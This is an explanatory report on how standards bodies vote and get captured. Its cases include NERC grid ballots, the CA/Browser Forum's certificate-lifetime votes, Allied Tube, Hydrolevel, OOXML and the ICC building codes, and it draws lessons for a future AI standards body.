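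The board accepted the task force's final recommendations in February 2026. According to Mitchell (2026), in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, the main parts are setting priorities twice a year, making more use of pools of expert volunteers, streamlining the ballots, and creating faster routes for urgent projects. Shockley observes in *Rebuilding the Runway While the Planes Are Still Landing* that very few of the companies subject to NERC's rules spend much time thinking about how those rules get written, which may help explain the shrinking voter roll.

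The reform also needed changes to the manual that governs the ballots, and those changes required a ballot too. ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, reported in its *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026) that members had until 9 October to join the ballot pool and would vote from 16 to 26 October. Anyone could comment on the related changes to NERC's general rules and committees, but only members of the voter roll, their proxies and registered contributors could comment on the manual.

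This gives existing voters a say over their own voting power. A reform that let each company join only one sector, as the standing-body option would have done, would take votes away from companies that now have four or five. Those companies had 46% of the weight in the physical security ballot, more than the just over one-third needed to block a change. Such a body may find it easier to change its procedures than to change who controls them.

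NERC's members do approve some reforms. RTO Insider's *NERC's Standards Process Changes Pass on Second Ballot* reports that an earlier revision of the manual passed by 183 votes to 7 after a first attempt had failed. But a reform may have to be weakened to win agreement. In an earlier round, NERC's advisers wanted projects that technical experts had already reviewed to go through a shorter comment process automatically. The proposal lacked support, so NERC clarified a committee's power to choose between the short process and the long one. Its staff later noticed more of these projects going through the long process than before. Overall, the reforms that took effect in late 2023 saved only a modest amount of time.

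### Rules for AI data centres

In 2026 NERC's voters considered standards for a different group of companies, the operators of large data centres and cryptocurrency mines. These sites can change their electricity use almost instantly, and if several disconnect at once, the surplus power can destabilise the grid. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that NERC evaluated 33,282 megawatts of operating data-centre load and found that models couldn't predict how 77% of it would behave during a disturbance.

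NERC had been working on the problem since 2024 and had already planned an accelerated schedule. On 16 July 2026 FERC made the schedule compulsory, ordering NERC to submit one or more standards by the end of the year. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that FERC also told NERC to propose a way to register data centres so that it could hold them directly responsible. Until then, data centres had mostly counted as ordinary customers under the grid's binding rules.

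The comment period lasted 30 days instead of the usual minimum of 45. By mid-October the standards had passed their final ballot and were on their way to the board (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They would apply to computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The standards still need FERC's approval to become binding.

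NERC made its submission about four months after FERC's order. The generator-model standard took more than three years to get from its first failed ballot to approval, although the comparison isn't entirely fair because NERC had done much of the groundwork on data centres before the order. The deadline clearly mattered, and it probably also mattered who would take on the new duties. Generator owners had to decide whether to accept new duties for their own equipment, while many of the new duties for data centres would fall on companies outside the traditional power industry.

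Data-centre operators can seek a vote as large electricity users. But even if enough of them joined to give that segment its full weight, they would have only one segment against the five that power companies fill. The large AI developers that run their own data centres could therefore have to obey a standard they had little chance of stopping. Their trade group, the Data Center Coalition, argued in response to earlier NERC guidance that the rules should not "single out one industry" for different treatment.

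That objection doesn't show that the standards are wrong. Power companies know a good deal about grid failures, and they also suffer when one customer's equipment destabilises the system. But a large majority is weaker evidence of a good rule when the companies voting for it won't bear most of the cost. A ballot that included more data-centre operators might have revealed cheaper ways to achieve the same protection, though it might also have taken much longer.

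The same trade group had more success at PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. PJM also groups members into sectors, and on 30 June 2026 it polled them on 24 proposals for dealing with the growth in demand. Mondaq's *PJM Takes A Step Forward In Dealing With Capacity Shortfall* (2026) reports that only one reached the two-thirds sector-weighted threshold that PJM used to gauge support. That proposal, from the Data Center Coalition and a group of utilities, would let utilities and large customers state in advance how much generating capacity they wanted PJM to buy for them. None of the 11 proposals for connecting new customers before there was enough capacity to serve them reached two-thirds.

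## What happened when browsers and certificate issuers voted on web security rules?

Power companies vote knowing that NERC's board or a regulator may overrule them. No public authority overrules votes on web security rules, but a few of the voters are powerful enough to impose a rule after losing the vote on it. Apple did so in 2020, and the companies that had blocked the rule have done little to resist similar ones since.

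### What a certificate does

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site proves its identity with a certificate, a digital file that ties the site's address to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities, or issuers, issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the address. Each certificate has an expiry date, after which browsers show a warning instead of the page.

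Anyone with the right software can produce a certificate, so a browser accepts only those from issuers on a trusted list. Google's Chrome Root Program sets minimum requirements for issuers on Chrome's list, and Google may remove an issuer that breaks them. Certificates from an issuer that Chrome doesn't trust have very little commercial value, because most visitors to sites that use them would see a warning.

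Issuers and browser makers have argued for years about how long a certificate may last. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) gives the case for short lifetimes. When certificates could last five years, it took five years to phase out those that relied on an outdated method (MD5). Anyone who steals a site's key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, and so can a previous owner of the address. A company that sells an address 30 days after getting a certificate for it could impersonate the buyer for another 795 days under the 825-day limit that applied in 2019, but for only 17 days under a 47-day limit. Issuers can cancel a certificate early, but browsers often fail to learn of the cancellation. But short lifetimes also mean more frequent replacements, each of which takes work unless software does it automatically, and a site that misses one becomes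 unreachable for most visitors.

### Two classes of voters

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary group in which issuers and browser makers vote on shared security requirements. According to its *Bylaws*, it has no regulatory power. The requirements matter because browser makers demand that every issuer on their lists comply with them.

Each organisation has one vote and must choose a class if it qualifies for both. The browser class also admits makers of other software that checks certificates, such as Cisco. An amendment needs a proposer, endorsements from two other members, at least seven days of discussion and seven days of voting on a public mailing list. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and "fifty percent (50%) plus one (1)" of the browser makers' votes, with at least one vote in favour from each class. Abstentions don't affect these thresholds.

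The quorum is more than half of the "active" members, counted as the average attendance at the last three meetings, so absent members can't hold up a ballot. In 2019 ten votes were enough for a quorum, although Helme (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, counted 60 eligible members, 40 of whom voted.

Website owners and their visitors have no class of their own and cannot vote, but they may join as "interested parties" and take part in discussions.

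| Ballot | Proposal | Issuers (yes–no–abstain) | Browser makers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC22, September 2019 | Cut the maximum lifetime from 825 days to 398 | 11–20–2 | 7–0–0 | Failed |
| SC31, July 2020 | Add browser makers' own rules, including the 398-day limit, to the standard | 15–4–1 | 5–0–1 | Passed |
| SC-081v3, April 2025 | Cut the maximum from 398 days to 47 in stages | 25–0–5 | 4–0–0 | Passed |

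### The issuers say no

Browser makers had previously disagreed. Helme records that in a similar ballot in 2017, Google and Mozilla voted for a shorter limit, Microsoft and Qihoo 360 voted against it, and Apple abstained. Nearly all the issuers opposed it. By 2019 the browser makers were united, and Google proposed the 398-day limit with endorsements from Apple and the issuer Let's Encrypt.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) gives the proposers' reasons. An issuer could check who controlled a web address, reuse that check for up to 825 days, and then issue a certificate that lasted another 825 days, so a mistake could persist for four and a half years. Some issuers had also backdated certificates to avoid new rules.

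The ballot failed because each class had to meet its own threshold and only 35% of the issuers' votes were in favour. The posted result includes a line saying that the issuers met their two-thirds threshold, but the counts contradict it. If the Forum had averaged the two classes, as in the earlier example of a mixed AI standards body, the proposal would have had 67.7% and just passed a two-thirds rule. Under NERC's formula, which would give a class of seven voters only 0.7 of the full weight, it would have had 62%, short of two-thirds.

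Bailey (2019), writing for the issuer Entrust Datacard in *Ballot SC22*, said the ballot addressed hypothetical problems without a full security analysis. Bailey cited surveys by three issuers, in which 82% of 3,850 website owners opposed the change. At least 70% of those who answered the DigiCert and Entrust surveys had no automatic way to replace certificates. Bailey wanted a special committee that included website owners to work out when shorter certificate lifetimes would be justified.

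The surveys are good evidence that the change would be a burden, but not of whether it was worthwhile, because issuers asked their own customers and nobody surveyed the visitors whom an impostor might deceive. Not every issuer objected. SSL.com voted yes, and Kemmerer (2019), in *Voting is Starting on Ballot SC22*, wrote that the company was moving towards shorter certificate lifetimes whatever the outcome.

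### Apple acts alone

Five months later, at the Forum's February 2020 meeting, Apple announced that it would adopt the 398-day limit on its own. Entrust (2020) told customers that Safari would not trust certificates valid for longer than that if they were issued from 1 September. The limit did not apply to certificates already in use.

Safari had only about 18% of the browser market, but Helme judged that this was enough for Apple to enforce the limit alone. A website normally shows the same certificate to every visitor, so a site that bought an 825-day certificate would save some work but lose almost a fifth of its audience. Issuers therefore had little reason to keep selling such certificates. A browser with 1% of the market would have had much less influence, because its users would probably have blamed the browser and switched. Google then announced the same limit for Chrome. Cooper,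 of the security firm PKI Solutions, said the two companies together accounted for more than 80% of browsers in use.

Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson would have preferred a decision by the Forum, but she wrote in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (Wilson, 2020), a discussion started by Apple's Clint Wilson, that "the ball is already rolling". By July, Mozilla had surveyed every issuer on its list and found that they all planned to comply by September. Mozilla also announced that it intended to adopt the limit even if the Forum voted against it again.

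The Forum voted that month on whether to add the browser makers' separate rules to the shared standard. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) explains that an issuer that wanted every browser to trust it already had to meet the strictest version of each rule. Rejecting the ballot would therefore have left issuers with the same limit and a less convenient set of documents.

Of the 20 issuers that had voted no in 2019, seven now voted yes, including GlobalSign and GoDaddy. Four voted no again, one abstained and eight did not vote. Most website owners could not have automated their systems in the ten months between the votes, so Apple's decision is the most likely reason for the change. This evidence is imperfect because the ballot also contained many less controversial rules. The Greek issuer HARICA, which had abstained in 2019, voted yes because it valued the ballot as a whole. Explaining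 this vote in *VOTING BEGINS*, Zacharopoulos (2020) called the 398-day limit controversial and restated HARICA's commitment to decisions by consensus.

### A unanimous vote for 47 days

In 2025 Apple proposed a much larger cut, endorsed by Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo. Discussion opened on 28 January, and members voted from 4 to 11 April. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 34 votes, none against the proposal, with a quorum of 16.

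Under the schedule in The SSL Store's *Industry to Shift to 47-Day SSL/TLS Certificate Validity by 2029*, the maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. Issuers will eventually have to check who controls an address at least every 10 days if they keep issuing certificates for it. A mistaken check could then affect certificates for at most 57 days, compared with four and a half years under the 2019 rules. SSL.com has issued 198-day certificates since 11 March 2026, according to an update to its *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

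Of the 20 issuers that voted no in 2019, six voted yes in 2025 and three abstained. The other 11 do not appear under the same names in the 2025 result, so the makeup of the issuer class had changed as well as its members' opinions.

Four of the five abstainers explained their doubts in the email thread *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), while the fifth, Entrust, gave no reason. SECOM, a Japanese issuer, supported shorter lifetimes but could not justify to its customers a limit of 47 days instead of 90. Taiwan's TWCA thought the last step was too drastic and worried that some sites would give up encryption. Japan Registry Services wasn't sure that website owners could keep to the timetable, and IdenTrust doubted the benefit for certificates that also confirm an organisation's identity.

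The proposal would have passed even if all five had voted no, because 83% of the issuers would still have been in favour and it would have taken 11 of the 30 to defeat it. A defeat might not have lasted either, since Google had already published its intention to introduce a 90-day limit "in a future policy update or CA/Browser Forum Ballot Proposal". Sectigo read out that passage on a podcast.

### How the power to act alone changes a vote

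Suppose an issuer expects a gradual move to shorter certificates to cost it $6 million, a similar limit imposed by browser makers at short notice to cost $10 million, and no change to cost nothing. If it is sure a no vote will preserve the present rules, it should vote no. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that browser makers will act anyway, defeating the ballot has an expected cost of $8 million, so it should vote yes. The two choices are equally good at 60%. The issuer's vote depends on this estimate even though its opinion of short certificates stays the same.

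The 25–0 result is therefore weak evidence that issuers thought 47 days was the right limit. It shows that they preferred the proposal, or at least did not mind it enough to oppose it, given the alternative they expected. Some had probably also changed their minds on the merits. They had lived with the 398-day limit for more than four years, automation had become more common, and the new schedule gave website owners almost four years to prepare for the final step.

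Members who cannot stop a change may still be able to use a ballot to influence its timing and wording. In the 2020 discussion that Wilson started, GlobalSign's Doug Beattie complained that changes were coming whether or not the Forum agreed to them. He suggested that if a security analysis showed shorter lifetimes were necessary, the industry should publish a single schedule reducing them in steps to four months by 2025. The 2025 ballot used the same approach with different numbers.

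Browser makers can only use this power to make the rules stricter, because the lowest limit set by the Forum or a major browser is the one that applies in practice. If every issuer and three of the four browser makers voted to return to 825 days, the ballot would pass, but Apple could keep the limit at 398 days for practically everyone. Each large browser maker can therefore block looser rules, even though the issuers' two-thirds threshold only lets them block stricter rules within the Forum. In general, a vote constrains the strongest member only to the extent that it can't get what it wants outside the vote.

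### Did browser makers dictate the result?

The complaint that browsers overrode the vote is partly justified. Apple took part in a ballot under agreed rules, lost, and imposed the same limit anyway. Issuers and website owners had to do most of the work of complying. Entrust had proposed a wider committee, but nobody took up the proposal before Apple acted.

By acting alone, Apple also produced a less carefully drafted rule. Beattie pointed out that Apple's email, its support article and its policy for issuers did not match. He could not tell whether longer certificates would only fail on Apple devices or would also count as a breach by the issuer. In May, Santoni was still asking Apple to publish a clear answer (*Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, 2020). A Forum ballot has to include the exact changes to the text, so members would have had a chance to find such gaps before voting.

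Google's Ryan Sleevi defended the browser makers in the same discussion as Beattie. When he complained that issuers did little to promote automation, Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert objected that most issuers supported it but many customers lacked the resources for it or refused to use it. Sleevi replied that an issuer that insisted on automation would lose customers to one that didn't, so issuers had little reason to push for better security themselves. He argued that the certificate system exists to assure users that they have reached the right site, and that browser makers set requirements on users' behalf.

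Sleevi's argument is convincing about the direction of the change. Under the Forum's rules, a little over a third of the voting issuers could block a protection for billions of people who had no vote, and browser makers had better reasons than issuers to care about those people. The argument is less convincing about the exact number of days. Impostors harm users, but so do outages when somebody forgets to replace a certificate for a hospital's or a bank's website. Those outages do little harm to browser makers, and users don't usually choose a browser for its certificate policy. Someone who had weighed both risks should have answered SECOM's question about 47 days or 90.

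### Who could act alone in AI?

An AI standards body might include, or depend on, organisations with similar power. If its members voted against requiring ten attempts at each hacking task, a large cloud provider could still refuse to host models that hadn't passed the longer test. A government could require the test in its contracts or by law. A bank or a phone maker that buys access for millions of people could also require it, on a smaller scale. Developers who expected this would have good reason to accept a ten-attempt test with a reasonable timetable.

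However, a cloud provider may lack several advantages that Apple had. A browser can read a certificate's expiry date and reject the certificate automatically. A cloud provider can't tell from a model's files whether the developer ran ten honest attempts, so it would need access for its own testers or a report from someone it trusted. Apple also gave up almost no revenue by rejecting long certificates, whereas a cloud provider could lose a very large customer to a competitor or to the developer's own data centres. That makes the cloud provider's threat less believable, and voters may ignore it.

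The major cloud companies also develop AI models or own stakes in companies that do. They could demand tests that their own models pass easily and their rivals' models don't. A government is better placed to act for hospital patients and others without a vote, but it may also be an eager customer for the most capable models.

Developers can also act outside the vote, by leaving. An issuer gains nothing by leaving the Forum, because browsers will still reject certificates that break the rules. But if an AI standard is voluntary, a developer can quit and continue selling its models. Suppose five of six developers want the protocol to require ten attempts, and the largest will leave if it requires more than three. The other five may then accept a weaker standard and vote for three to keep the largest in, even though they have more than enough votes for ten.

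## How have such votes been captured, and which safeguards work?

Apple lost a vote on certificates but got what it wanted outside the voting process. A company can also win the vote itself by changing who votes, who interprets the text, or how much the other members know about the voters' loyalties. Capture means that one interest controls a standards process and serves itself in a way that undermines the standard's purpose. Control is usually easier to prove than harm to that purpose, because the winners nearly always have a safety argument, sometimes a good one.

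### Packing the meeting

Electrical conduit is the tubing that protects wires inside walls and ceilings. In the late 1970s, a company called Carlon made a flexible plastic version that cost less to install than steel, and it wanted the National Electrical Code to permit the product. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body with about 31,500 members, revises the code every three years, and most US states adopt it as law with little or no change.

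*Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (Lumbard, 1987), the appeals court's opinion in the case that followed, describes the procedure. A panel of experts considered each proposal first, and no single interest could hold more than a third of the panel's seats. The panel rejected plastic conduit, then approved it in December 1979 after Carlon supplied more test results. The final vote was at the annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could overturn the panel's decision.

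Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest US producer of steel conduit, met other steel companies in January and February 1980, and they agreed to bring as many voters as they could. Allied signed up 155 people, including employees, sales agents, the agents' own employees and the wife of its national sales director, and spent more than $100,000 on their memberships and expenses. With the other companies' recruits, the steel side had 230 votes. At the meeting where the recruits voted, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. None of Allied's recruits spoke against the proposal, and few had the documents needed to follow the debate.

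The members voted 394 to 390 to send the proposal back to the panel, and this vote kept plastic conduit out of the 1981 code. The recruits were 29% of the voters. If they all voted to send the proposal back, 70% of the other voters backed plastic conduit (390 to 164).

NFPA's board denied Carlon's appeal, finding that Allied had circumvented the rules but not violated them. Carlon then asked for an interim amendment, but a subcommittee of the board decided the matter wasn't urgent enough. Carlon also sued, and a jury found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It put Carlon's lost profits at $3.8 million, which US antitrust law triples.

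The trial judge set the verdict aside because antitrust law does not apply to companies that lobby a government for legislation, even to hurt a competitor. Since so many governments adopted the code, he treated lobbying NFPA as lobbying them. The appeals court disagreed and reinstated the verdict. Lumbard wrote that legislators answer to voters, while nothing comparable stops a private body from acting against the public interest. The Supreme Court affirmed that decision 7 to 2 in June 1988, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*. It held that companies with a financial stake that take part in a private body's decision are liable for the harm the standard itself does in the market. Carlon's claim stayed within that limit, since it sought no damages for sales lost as a result of a state writing the code into law.

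Allied's lawyer presented a serious defence at the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). NFPA openly let interested members choose representatives and instruct them how to vote. Burning plastic conduit can give off toxic fumes, and both lower courts accepted that there was scientific evidence of a hazard. When NFPA admitted the product in 1984, it did so only for buildings of up to three storeys. On this view, the vote allowed time to examine a danger that the panel had underrated.

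Carlon's lawyer replied that members would have reached a different consensus if Allied had not diluted their votes. One justice asked whether it would also have been subversion to telephone existing members who made steel conduit and urge them all to attend. The lawyer said it probably would not. That distinction is hard to defend in principle, because both methods fill the meeting with people who have already decided. But the number of existing members is limited, whereas a company can recruit new ones until it has enough. The three-storey limit suggests that Allied was partly right about the fire risk, but the vote did not establish this, because the people who decided it had contributed no evidence.

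### Writing the question and the answer

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers. In 1971 the code required a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell below the lowest visible part of a gauge. A small company, Hydrolevel, had just won a major customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, with a device that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, so that bubbles and surges didn't trigger it.

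According to *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011), John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company, and together they drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would satisfy the code. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, not knowing that he had helped write it. ASME's procedures let a subcommittee chairman answer alone as long as the reply was "unofficial". Hardin replied that devices with a delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay at a safe level, and ASME sent his reply on its own letterhead.

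McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the letter to customers as evidence that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. Hydrolevel found out months later and obtained a correction that allowed a delay if the fuel still stopped before the water got too low. By then many customers had made up their minds, and Hydrolevel went bankrupt before its case came to trial.

The two companies settled, for $725,000 and $75,000. ASME refused, arguing that it wasn't responsible for what volunteers did without its permission. Lumbard, who also wrote the appeals court's opinion in this case, records a jury award of $3.3 million and a trial judgment of $7.5 million. Hoke puts the eventual judgment against ASME at $4.5 million. According to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mech. Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel* (1982), ASME had to pay because it had lent the two men its reputation and was in the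 best position to prevent abuse of it. If a standards body were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have a reason to avoid finding out what its committees were doing.

Nobody amended the boiler code or held a ballot. Voting rules don't prevent capture through the interpretation of existing rules, and evaluation protocols offer many openings for it. Suppose members agree that an AI model gets ten attempts at each hacking task. Somebody still has to decide whether a run that crashes halfway counts as an attempt. If a developer's employee decides this alone, they may be able to turn a fail into a pass.

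### Joining in time for one ballot

Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, reached ISO and IEC in December 2006 through a fast-track process for standards that another body has already approved. The joint technical committee then had 30 participating members, the only countries whose votes count toward the required two-thirds majority. It had 41 when the ballot closed in September 2007. Computerworld's *Critics* lists the newcomers as Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Ecuador, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela.

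These countries could have voted without upgrading, but upgrading made their votes count in the test that the format was more likely to fail. Nine of the eleven voted yes, one voted no and one abstained, according to Updegrove (2007), in *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due*. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer, campaigned against the format, but he took the figures from Rick Jelliffe, who disagreed with him about what they meant.

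The format still failed both tests. Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) reports that 53% of participating members voted in favour and that 26% of all votes were against, above the 25% limit. MyBroadband reported that Microsoft issued a press release headed "Strong Global Support" because 51 national bodies had voted yes.

The rules allowed a second round. The national bodies had sent 3,500 comments on just over 1,000 separate issues. At a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008, members discussed the issues they considered most important and settled the rest by vote. National bodies then had 30 days to change their original votes. This time 75% of participating members were in favour and 14% of all votes were against, so the format passed. ISO (2008) credits the revisions for this result.

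| Participating members | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 17–15 (53%): fails | 24–8 (75%): passes |
| Without the 11 late joiners | 8–14 (36%): fails | 15–7 (68%) if the 11 voted as before: passes |

The September figure in the second row agrees with Leenaars (2007), in *ooXML*, who counted about 14 votes against among the original 30. The late joiners therefore greatly changed the first ballot's tally but not its outcome, and they probably didn't decide the second ballot either. Even if Trinidad and Tobago had switched from abstaining to yes, the other members would have split 14 to 7, exactly two-thirds. The format passed mainly because long-standing members changed their minds or stopped objecting.

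Some of the pressure on members came at national level. In Sweden, more than twenty companies joined the national committee shortly before its vote and backed the format. A Microsoft employee had sent an email that appeared to promise business partners compensation for doing so. The recruiting had broken no rule, but the Swedish body annulled its vote because one company had voted twice, and then abstained.

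Updegrove thought the pattern among the late joiners was clear, since eight of the eleven didn't vote in a later ballot on another subject. Jelliffe answered that countries that had opposed the format were also neglecting their duties. By his count, about 18 of the last 28 members to join the document-format subcommittee had been inactive, including many that joined well before the final rush. He saw nothing improper in a country caring about only one standard. Nobody proved that Microsoft arranged each upgrade, and Jelliffe's figures weaken that inference, but they don't explain why nine out of ten late joiners who took a side chose the same one.

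The newcomers also did damage that nobody seems to have intended. Ballots in that subcommittee were valid only if half the participating members voted or abstained, and about 90% of past ballots had met this quorum. Updegrove's *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (2007) reported that after the rush, work on unrelated standards halted because too few members replied.

### Voters with an undisclosed employer

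IEEE's wireless committees give votes to individuals who attend enough meetings and who are supposed to use their own technical judgement. In 2006 the 802.20 group was writing a standard for mobile broadband. Qualcomm and Kyocera supported the leading proposals. Intel and Motorola, which backed a competing technology called WiMAX, complained about how the group was run. The group's chairman turned out to have been a paid consultant to Qualcomm, and several voters who appeared independent were consultants too.

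On 8 June 2006 the IEEE Standards Association's board suspended all the group's work until October, citing a lack of transparency, possible "dominance" and other irregularities. It then replaced the officers with people who had no stake in the result and made participants declare whom they represented. In July 2007 the group's overseers gave each organisation a single vote, however many people it sent.

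In June 2008, the reformed group approved a standard that still drew largely on the technology Qualcomm and Kyocera had supported. The earlier votes may therefore have reflected technical merit, or at least the lack of another candidate. The companies that complained also stood to gain from the delay. The suspension was still justified, because some of the engineers who supported the proposal worked for its sponsor, and other members could not tell how many supporters were independent. Few companies used the standard, and the group became inactive in 2011.

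### Who should vote on building codes?

The International Code Council (ICC) writes the model codes that most US states and cities use for new buildings. Anyone may propose a change or argue about it, and a committee that includes industry members makes a recommendation. For most codes, the final vote belongs to representatives of public authorities, such as building inspectors and fire officials. The ICC reasons that these officials have to enforce the code and don't profit from it. A local government can appoint between four and twelve voters, depending on its population.

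Supporters of a safety rule filled a meeting too in 2008. Fire officials and sprinkler makers wanted the code to require sprinklers in all new houses. The committee had recommended against it, so the proposal needed two-thirds of the final vote instead of a simple majority. It had won a majority the year before but missed two-thirds. A coalition then campaigned to bring more fire officials to the September meeting in Minneapolis, where the rule passed by 1,283 votes to 470, or 73%.

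The home builders complained that the sprinkler industry had helped pay the officials' travel costs, and that officials who came for a single item had outvoted those who worked on the whole code. They also argued that smoke alarms saved most of the same lives for much less money. The fire officials replied that they had no financial interest in sprinklers, that alarms don't put out fires, and that small departments couldn't otherwise afford to attend. With 470 votes against, the proposal would have failed only if 344 of its supporters had stayed at home. Most states later removed the requirement when they adopted the code, with California and Maryland the main exceptions.

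This looks much like what Allied did. The sprinkler makers had a commercial interest, and the new voters decided the result. Unlike Allied's voters, though, these were public officials who knew about fires and could have voted no without losing their jobs. That makes capture less likely, but a fire official may still give too little thought to the price of a house.

The builders also had an advantage through a written agreement, which the *New York Times* revealed in October 2019. It gave the National Association of Home Builders four of the eleven seats on each of two committees that dealt with houses, so the builders needed only two of the other seven members for a majority. If a committee rejected a proposal, its supporters needed two-thirds of the officials to revive it. The Council defended the agreement as a way to get builders' knowledge into a code they had to follow, while critics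 objected to the number of seats and the secrecy.

Later in 2019, officials voted online on the next energy code. Mayors and energy-efficiency groups had urged cities to register all the voters they were entitled to, and turnout rose sharply. The officials approved several measures that the committees had rejected. Builders and the gas industry appealed, arguing that many of the new voters had little to do with building codes and had followed voting guides from campaign groups. The Council upheld the votes but removed some of the measures, including wiring for electric appliances and car chargers, which it ruled were outside the code's scope.

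In March 2021 the Council's board ended the officials' final vote on the energy code. It gave the job of writing the code to committees with a mix of interests, where government officials would hold a third of the seats. The board said this would allow longer and better-informed debate than a yes-or-no vote on hundreds of separate proposals. Builders welcomed the change. Many cities and environmental groups opposed it, pointing out that the Council had ended the officials' final vote only on the code where they had just defeated the industry.

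Both sides have a case. An official who votes on hundreds of proposals by following a list contributes little knowledge, and under the jury theorem, adding voters who copy the same guide doesn't make the result more accurate. But the board could have dealt with that directly, for example by requiring voters to have some responsibility for buildings or energy. Instead it took the final say away from the only class of voters without a commercial stake. The new committees didn't settle the dispute. After gas and appliance groups appealed, the board moved several electrification measures in the 2024 code from the main text to optional appendices.

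### Which safeguards would have changed the results?

| Case | Would probably have changed the result | Would probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic conduit, 1980 | One vote per company; a six-month wait; two-thirds to overturn the panel | One-third limit; disclosure; appeal |
| Boiler cutoffs, 1971 | Disclosure; review by the full subcommittee | One-third limit; waiting period |
| Document format, 2008 | None of those tested here | Waiting period; disclosure |
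| Mobile broadband, 2006 | None clearly, though disclosure and one vote per organisation made the later result more credible | One-third limit without disclosure |
| Home sprinklers, 2008 | A ban on industry money for travel, if it had kept 344 supporters away | Disclosure; appeal |
| Energy code, 2019 | A final vote by a mixed committee | Appeal over who could vote |

Balance rules do less than their prominence suggests. For safety standards, ANSI's usual criterion is that no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on the voting body. (For other standards, it is usually only that no category may hold a majority.) With a two-thirds threshold and full turnout, no category can then pass or block an amendment alone. NFPA had such a limit on its expert panels, and the panel approved plastic conduit. The limit didn't apply to the annual meeting, but it wouldn't have helped there,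 because the steel recruits made up only 29% of the voters. When a vote needs a simple majority, a group of that size voting together wins if three in ten of the other voters join it.

A balance rule also depends on how it categorizes members. James worked for a manufacturer and Hardin for an insurer, so on paper they represented different interests. At the ICC, a one-third limit would have reduced the builders from four committee seats to three, so they would have needed votes from three of the other eight members instead of two of the other seven. That might have saved a few proposals. But the same kind of rule, applied to the energy code in 2021, treated public officials as another industry and limited them to a third of the seats.

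### Counting companies and finding their allies

A limit of one vote per company would have defeated Allied even if it had excluded only a few of the 155 recruits, because the motion won by four votes and would have failed on a tie. A rule that covered only Allied and its subsidiaries would have removed the executives and employees but missed the sales agents and their staff, who worked for separate businesses. The same weakness was clearer in Sweden, where a rule against double voting caught one company but not the others that had joined together.

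Voting by organisation, which 802.20 eventually adopted, gives a company that sends fifty engineers the same vote as one that sends two. It works only if the body knows who pays whom. Suppose an AI developer sends one delegate to a standards body, and three testing laboratories that get most of their income from that developer send one each. A rule based on ownership would count these as four independent members, but a rule that also considered major sources of income would let the body treat them as one interest, or at least put the laboratories in the developer's class.

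Disclosure changes a result when somebody has the power to act on it, by choosing another person to answer, moving a member to a different class or refusing to count a vote. Disclosure alone would not have stopped Allied, whose opposition to plastic conduit was already known. It would very likely have protected Hydrolevel, because ASME would hardly have asked Hardin to answer a letter that it knew he had helped to draft. Hoke reports that ASME and other bodies changed their procedures after the case, so that interpretations need consensus as standards do. If the full subcommittee had reviewed the 1971 reply, James and Hardin would have had to persuade people who didn't share their interest.

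### Waiting periods

A short waiting period before new members can vote favours whichever side plans first. In 1980, NFPA already let only people who had been members for at least 30 days vote, but the rule hurt Carlon, the side it should have protected. Allied had started in January, while Carlon's organiser believed that the meeting could not send the proposal back to the panel and learned otherwise around 18 April, too late to recruit anyone for the vote on 20 May.

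A 180-day wait, which NFPA later adopted, would have required voters to join by late November 1979. The panel approved plastic conduit in December, too late for anyone to recruit voters in response. A body can get the same protection, with less harm to genuine newcomers, by fixing the list of voters on the day it accepts a proposal. A startup that joins in March could then vote on anything proposed later, but not on a dispute already under way.

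A patient company can get around either version of the waiting period. Dues for a hundred inactive members are small compared with what a market is worth, and the ISO example shows that established members can be persuaded too. A waiting period is most useful when combined with a limit on votes per company, because a company then has to find many separate organisations willing to join long before their votes are needed.

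### Appeals

Most of the appeals in these cases failed because no one had broken a rule. NFPA's board considered only whether Allied had broken a rule, and found that it hadn't. The Swedish committee could annul its vote because one company had broken a rule, but the conduct of twenty others that had followed the rules was not grounds for annulment. An appeals panel needs express authority to order a new vote when someone has obeyed the rules but defeated their purpose.

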